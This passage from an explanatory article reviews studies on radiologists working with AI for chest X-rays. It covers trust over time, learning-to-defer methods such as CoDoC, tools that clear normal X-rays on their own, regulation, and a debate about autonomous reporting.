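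Low effort does not seem to explain why the radiologists did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues offered a random subset of participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, and this had no significant effect on accuracy in any condition. But no patient depended on the answers, and no radiologist could be sued for a mistake. In practice, these stakes might make radiologists more careful, or more reluctant to overrule the software.

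### Two years of use in a hospital

The participants in these experiments used the software for a few hours or weeks, but radiologists may learn over time when to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.

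The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully. The software may also have improved. Some radiologists still rejected half of its positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether the radiologist or the software was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, both agreed that there was no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans taken within 30 days. Many of these diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time. Each radiologist read almost twice as many scans per month as before, and patient mortality did not change.

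## Can a system decide which X-rays the model reads and which a radiologist reads?

Radiologists often gain little from seeing the model's answer, so a hospital might do better to assign each X-ray to either the model or a radiologist alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that dividing the X-rays this way could save money, and Raghu and colleagues found that the same approach reduced errors on retinal photographs. The hospital would need a deferral rule to decide, for each new X-ray, whether to accept the model's answer or pass the case to a radiologist.

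### Passing on the cases the model is unsure about

The simplest rule uses only the model's confidence. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a radiologist's reading carries a penalty of *c*. A model that gives its answer a probability of *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so it should answer only when 1 − *p* is below *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the model reads the X-rays for which *p* is above 0.9 and defers the rest to a radiologist.

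In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) tested a rule that sent X-rays to radiologists when the model's score was uncertain. They used X-rays of 50 patients with suspected pneumonia, 20 of whom had it. Their model, CheXMax, was a version of CheXNet they had retrained on CheXpert. It classified an X-ray as positive if the score was above 4%, and the team treated scores between 2.5% and 5.5% as uncertain. Twenty X-rays fell in that range and went to a group of radiologists.

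Thirteen radiologists took part, in groups of seven and six. Each group used software called Swarm, in which members together pull a disc on the screen towards one of five probability ranges. They could watch the disc move but could not talk to one another, and they decided every case within a minute.

| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXMax alone | 82% | 90% | 77% |
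| Groups of radiologists alone | 84% | 70% | 93% |
| CheXMax, with unsure cases going to the groups | 91% | 88% | 93% |

The average radiologist working alone was right 76% of the time. Patel and colleagues give the combined accuracy as 92% in one place and 91% in another, and their other numbers fit 91%. The two groups read 50 X-rays each, and CheXMax alone would have been right for 82 of these 100 readings. The groups changed 11 of its answers, all of them low-confidence findings of pneumonia. Ten changes were correct and one was wrong, which brought the total to 91. CheXMax tended to raise false alarms and the radiologists tended to miss pneumonias, so asking the radiologists only about doubtful cases worked better than asking them about every case.

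The team chose the range of unsure scores on the same 50 X-rays, which usually makes a result look better than it is. But the exact range mattered little here, since accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% when anywhere from 16% to 32% of the X-rays went to the groups. The choice of patients is a bigger worry because the study left out everyone whose first radiologist had been wrong, and those X-rays are probably the hardest for other radiologists too. It counted a patient as having pneumonia only if the hospital's radiologist had said so at the time, and as not having it only if that radiologist had called the X-ray negative.

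The arrangement also saved no work. A group of six or seven radiologists read each of the 20 deferred X-rays, making 120 to 140 readings in total, compared with 50 if one radiologist had read every X-ray.

### Comparing the model with the radiologist

A rule that looks only at the model's confidence ignores the fact that some X-rays confuse radiologists as well. Here are two invented cases:

| X-ray | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Better reader |
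|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow behind the heart | 65% | 60% | Model |
| Skin fold that looks like a pneumothorax | 90% | 98% | Radiologist |

With an 80% cut-off, the confidence rule would send the faint shadow to the radiologist and leave the skin fold to the model, when it should do the opposite.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the model and the expert as one system and try to reduce the errors of the whole. For an X-ray *x* with the correct answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the expert's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The system loss is

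L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is simply the share of X-rays that the system gets wrong. A hospital can add a charge for the radiologist's time to the second term.

The ideal rule is to defer whenever

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on an X-ray like this one. The right side is the probability of the more likely answer, which is the best chance any model could have of being right from the image.

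Both sides depend only on the X-ray, even if the radiologist knows more. The rule therefore makes the same choice for two men with the same white patch, even if one has a fever and the other has swollen ankles. But if radiologists who can look up the history do well on patches like this, the left side will be large, and the system will send both men to a radiologist without needing either man's history.

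### Training the model and the rule together

Raghu and colleagues trained their diagnostic model first and then trained other programs to predict who would err. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model trained by itself uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the expert will read anyway. They give the example of a very simple model that can only draw a straight line between ill and healthy patients. If the patients form two groups that need different lines, one line fitted to both may fit neither. If the expert already reads one group perfectly, the model should ignore that group and learn the other.

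Learning to defer means training the model and the deferral rule for each other in this way. The system loss is no use for this directly, because it only counts errors, and a small change to the network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother surrogate loss. For a yes-or-no question, they give the network a third output, "defer", and convert the three outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss for one X-ray is

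L = −log *p*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*) · log *p*(defer)

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it shrinks as the network gives deferring a higher probability.

One can check that this leads to the ideal rule. Among many X-rays that look alike, let *a* be the share with the disease and *e* the share that the expert gets right. The average loss is

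−*a* · log *p*(yes) − (1 − *a*) · log *p*(no) − *e* · log *p*(defer)

which is lowest when the three numbers are in proportion to *a*, 1 − *a* and *e*. Since they must add up to 1, each is its weight divided by 1 + *e*. If 70% of the patients are ill and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37 for yes, 0.16 for no and 0.47 for defer. "Defer" comes out highest exactly when *e* exceeds both *a* and 1 − *a*.

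This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can learn any pattern. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, show that the method can fail with simpler models, even when a perfect division of the cases exists. One reason is that the first term still penalises the model for its errors on cases that it hands over. Their alternative is

L = −2 log [ *p*(*y*) + 1(*m* = *y*) · *p*(defer) ]

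which is low as long as the network either favours the correct answer or defers to an expert who is right. They also prove that for linear models no fast algorithm can always find a good division, under a standard assumption of computer science.

### A simulated radiologist

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on five findings in CheXpert, using labels that software had extracted from reports. The "expert" was a program, not a radiologist, and its chance of giving the correct label depended on whether the X-ray showed support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers. They reasoned that patients with such devices often have a medical history that a radiologist would know about. In the main experiment, the program was always right on X-rays with devices and right 70% of the time on the others.

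The jointly trained system reached an AUC 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the finding, than a system that compared separately trained predictions of the model's and the expert's errors. Both systems did better than a rule based only on the model's confidence. But when the expert had the same 70% chance of being right on every X-ray, predicting the expert's errors added nothing to the confidence rule, and the advantage of joint training shrank to 0.010 or less. A system can learn to predict when an expert will be wrong only if the expert's errors follow a pattern visible in the image.

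The labels described what radiologists had seen in the X-ray, so a good enough model would need no help. To imitate side information, the researchers also covered one side of the chest in every training and test X-ray while leaving the simulated expert's accuracy unchanged. All the methods now did much worse, but the jointly trained system still did best.

Covering the lung resembles missing information in one way, because more training data cannot recover what the model never sees. But it is an easy version of the problem, because the expert's advantage still depended on support devices, many of which were presumably visible in the uncovered half. A radiologist who knows about a patient's fever may have an advantage that nothing in the image indicates.

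### Labels from real radiologists

Mozannar and colleagues later used about 4,000 ChestX-ray14 images that Google's radiologists had relabelled. One radiologist's label, picked at random, served as the human answer, and the radiologists' consensus was the reference standard. They found these accuracies:

| How the system decides whether to defer | Airspace opacity | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence alone | 89.9% | 97.2% |
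| Separate predictions of who will err | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| Joint training, 2020 loss | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| Joint training, 2023 loss | 91.3% | 97.6% |

Joint training helped a little on airspace opacity and not at all on pneumothorax. The largest gain on airspace opacity was about 11 X-rays in a test set of about 800. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the separate predictions first.

Overall accuracy can understate the benefit of sending some X-rays to a radiologist, because it also counts the X-rays the model read itself. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of deferral on only the deferred cases. When a system sent about a fifth of the airspace-opacity X-rays to radiologists, their accuracy on those X-rays was about 21 percentage points higher than the model's would have been. Across all the X-rays, that is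 a gain of about 4 points.

The gain on deferred X-rays was about 26 points for men. For women it was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women, which goes further than their data, because women may also have gained by an amount too small to detect in this sample. A hospital would still want to check for a difference between men and women before relying on a deferral rule.

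### CoDoC and tuberculosis screening

A hospital that buys a commercial product usually can't use joint training, because it can't retrain the model. CoDoC, developed by researchers at Google and DeepMind, works with any product that gives a score. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs the model's score, the doctor's opinion and the true answer for each past case. It doesn't use the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough.

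CoDoC estimates how much a doctor's reading would help at each score *z*. Let λ be the weight that the hospital puts on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. Where the model says no, the benefit of deferring is

λ · P(*z*, doctor says yes | ill) − (1 − λ) · P(*z*, doctor says yes | healthy)

because the doctor may find a disease that the model missed or may raise a false alarm. Where the model says yes, the benefit is

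(1 − λ) · P(*z*, doctor says no | healthy) − λ · P(*z*, doctor says no | ill)

CoDoC defers to the radiologist at scores where the estimated benefit of doing so is positive, usually those in the middle of the range. Because the data include few ill patients, the estimates vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them. At each score, it compares patients whom the model can't tell apart, much as Alur and colleagues did with their groups of patients.

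In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) evaluated CoDoC using data from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who had come to three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, which detects the bacteria's genetic material in the laboratory and was the reference standard. Three radiologists and five commercial products had assessed the X-rays for possible tuberculosis. The researchers trained CoDoC on data from half the people and tested it on the other half.

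| Reader | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 89.4% | 62.4% | | |
| Product 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| Product 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| Product 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Product 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

For products 1 to 3, deferral with CoDoC significantly raised specificity, and radiologists had to read only 26% to 34% of the X-rays. Among 1,000 people without tuberculosis, product 3 with CoDoC would send 50 fewer for an unnecessary Xpert test. This evidence is stronger than that from most deferral studies because the radiologists did not help set the reference standard.

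Sensitivity fell slightly for all five products. The researchers counted it as "no worse" if it fell by up to 5 percentage points, which is a generous margin for an infectious disease. Products 4 and 5 lost about 1 point of sensitivity and gained almost 3 points of specificity, but a higher threshold might have achieved the same result without any radiologists.

Dvijotham and colleagues also looked for the best result that any rule based on the score could have achieved. They let the system defer in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases themselves, which would normally overstate how well it works on new cases. Even then, for the two strongest products, the system hardly improved on the product alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it sets up a deferral system. This limit applies only to rules that use the score alone. A rule that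 also uses the image might still find patients on whom radiologists do better.

CoDoC helped more in breast screening. On past mammograms from the UK, where two doctors normally read each case and a third may settle disagreements, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' readings by two thirds. No clinic had divided its patients between a model and doctors in this way, and Dvijotham and Cemgil stress that all this research was theoretical and used historical data.

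### Adding a radiologist who sees the model's answer

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, give the system three choices: accept the model's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist and show the model's answer. They used Collab-CXR, a public release of data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, with 324 X-rays and 14 findings. They also used two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The table gives the accuracy per finding:

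| Reader or system | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists with the model's answer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best ordinary deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best deferral with three choices | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral was no better than the model alone, and the extra choice seems to add 5.5 percentage points. That would be surprising, because Agarwal and colleagues had calculated from the same experiment that giving a radiologist the model's answer is rarely the best choice.

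The system reached 97.5% when its only input was the type of finding, such as fracture or effusion. With that input, it can only learn a fixed list that assigns each finding to one of the three readers. This works if each reader is consistently good at some findings and bad at others, but the system then treats every patient alike and does not pick out difficult X-rays. It deferred 38% of the decisions, or about five of the 14 findings. If those are the same five for every patient, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray.

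The fixed list also suggests that ordinary deferral could have scored higher than 92.0%. The model was clearly better than the unaided radiologists on effusion, cardiomegaly and fracture, yet their average accuracy was almost the same. The radiologists must therefore have been better on some of the other findings, and a list that gave each finding to the better of the two would have been more accurate than either. Ordinary deferral had the information to learn this list but didn't. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental features of the training cases. Whatever the reason, the 5.5 points probably overstate the benefit of the third choice.

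High accuracy is easy to reach here too, because always answering no would have been right about 94% of the time on the longer list of findings that Martin analysed. That is higher than the accuracy of the model or the radiologists on Collab-CXR, and only 3 or 4 percentage points below that of the best system.

Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the team pooled their answers into one probability for each finding on each X-ray. A pooled answer is usually more accurate than a single reader's, so a hospital with one radiologist on duty might gain less. The sample is also small. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and found little variation, but every split drew on the same 324 X-rays. When they also gave their best system a general numerical summary of each image, its accuracy fell to between 93% and 94%. A system trained with a surrogate loss like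 Mozannar and Sontag's never got above 94.4%. Both results suggest that there were too few X-rays for the systems to learn subtle patterns.

The larger collections do not settle the question, because no radiologist had read those X-rays with a model's help. The team simulated both the model and the assisted radiologists by taking the correct answers and flipping some of them, at a rate that depended on the finding. A system that chooses a reader according to the finding is almost certain to do well on such data. Ordinary deferral beat every individual reader in both collections, which is another reason to doubt its poor result on Collab-CXR.

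### Letting the model report normal X-rays

A much simpler division has come closest to routine use. The model reports the X-rays it is almost certain are normal, and radiologists read all the others.

Plesner and colleagues tested this on 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals, as RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports. Two chest radiologists judged 730 of the X-rays unremarkable, meaning that they showed nothing of clinical importance, and the other 1,231 remarkable. The commercial tool in the study scores 85 findings, and its maker adapted it to use the highest of these scores as the probability that an X-ray is remarkable. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

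| Tool's sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed | Share of all X-rays the tool would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

The radiologists' original reports missed 158 remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Another chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the reports or the tool. A miss counted as critical if this radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor, checked the patient's file or explicitly asked for follow-up scans. The rate of critical misses was 1.1% for the reports and lower for the tool at both settings in the table.

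Plesner concludes that a tool working alone must be more sensitive than radiologists. When the researchers set the tool to the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, its misses were on average more serious than theirs. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. Even at 98.0%, the tool missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour, which looked like a harmless thickening of the pleura. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The tool would have caught it at a setting of 99.0%.

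The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells a system that does this, ChestLink, which received a European CE mark in 2022. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation of ChestLink on 82,761 X-rays. Of these, 37,048 were normal according to their radiology reports, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the normal ones. That is 12% of all the X-rays, so radiologists would still have to read the other 88%.

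ChestLink also classified 426 X-rays as normal when their reports described them as abnormal. The researchers considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, about one for every 650 X-rays that ChestLink classified as normal. Because the study judged ChestLink against the reports, the count leaves out any disease that both ChestLink and the original reader missed, and it may include some cases in which ChestLink was right.

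### What regulators allow

European rules allow software to report normal chest X-rays on its own, as ChestLink's CE mark shows. US rules also allow some diagnoses without a doctor, since the FDA authorised IDx-DR for retinal photographs in 2018.

Hall (2026) reports in *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that in June 2026 the FDA gave this designation to software that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of the software but does not authorise its sale.

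For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization conditionally recommends software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays in people aged 15 or over, according to *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children*. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains that the software only selects people for a laboratory test, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test. Many of the places that need screening are short of trained readers, so without the software the X-ray might not be read at all.

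### The debate among radiologists

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* summarises a debate at the society's 2025 annual meeting between two Philadelphia radiologists over whether AI should read chest X-rays without a human. Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reporting them does not require a medical degree. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

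Jha's premise is too strong for pneumonia, because the American Thoracic Society's guideline still requires an image to confirm the diagnosis, and that image is often an X-ray. His argument works better for routine X-rays that doctors expect to be normal.

The Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong, whom RSNA asked to comment, is mainly concerned about models that write whole reports. She estimates that 15% to 20% of such reports contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that never existed. When she compared four models, radiologists were willing to accept between 28% and 67% of each model's reports. She expects the false statements to disappear soon but thinks AI should not work alone until they do.

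This is a good reason to keep a radiologist between a report-writing model and the patient. It applies much less to tools like ChestLink, which only have to recognise a normal X-ray. Their main danger is that they could overlook a tumour. With a strict threshold, the Danish tool was better at avoiding this than the radiologists' own reports. Plesner still wants a trial on new patients before hospitals adopt it widely.

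Hong's other objection applies to both kinds of software. A radiologist who signs a report takes legal responsibility for it, but Hong sees no clear rules yet on who is responsible when software working alone misses a disease.
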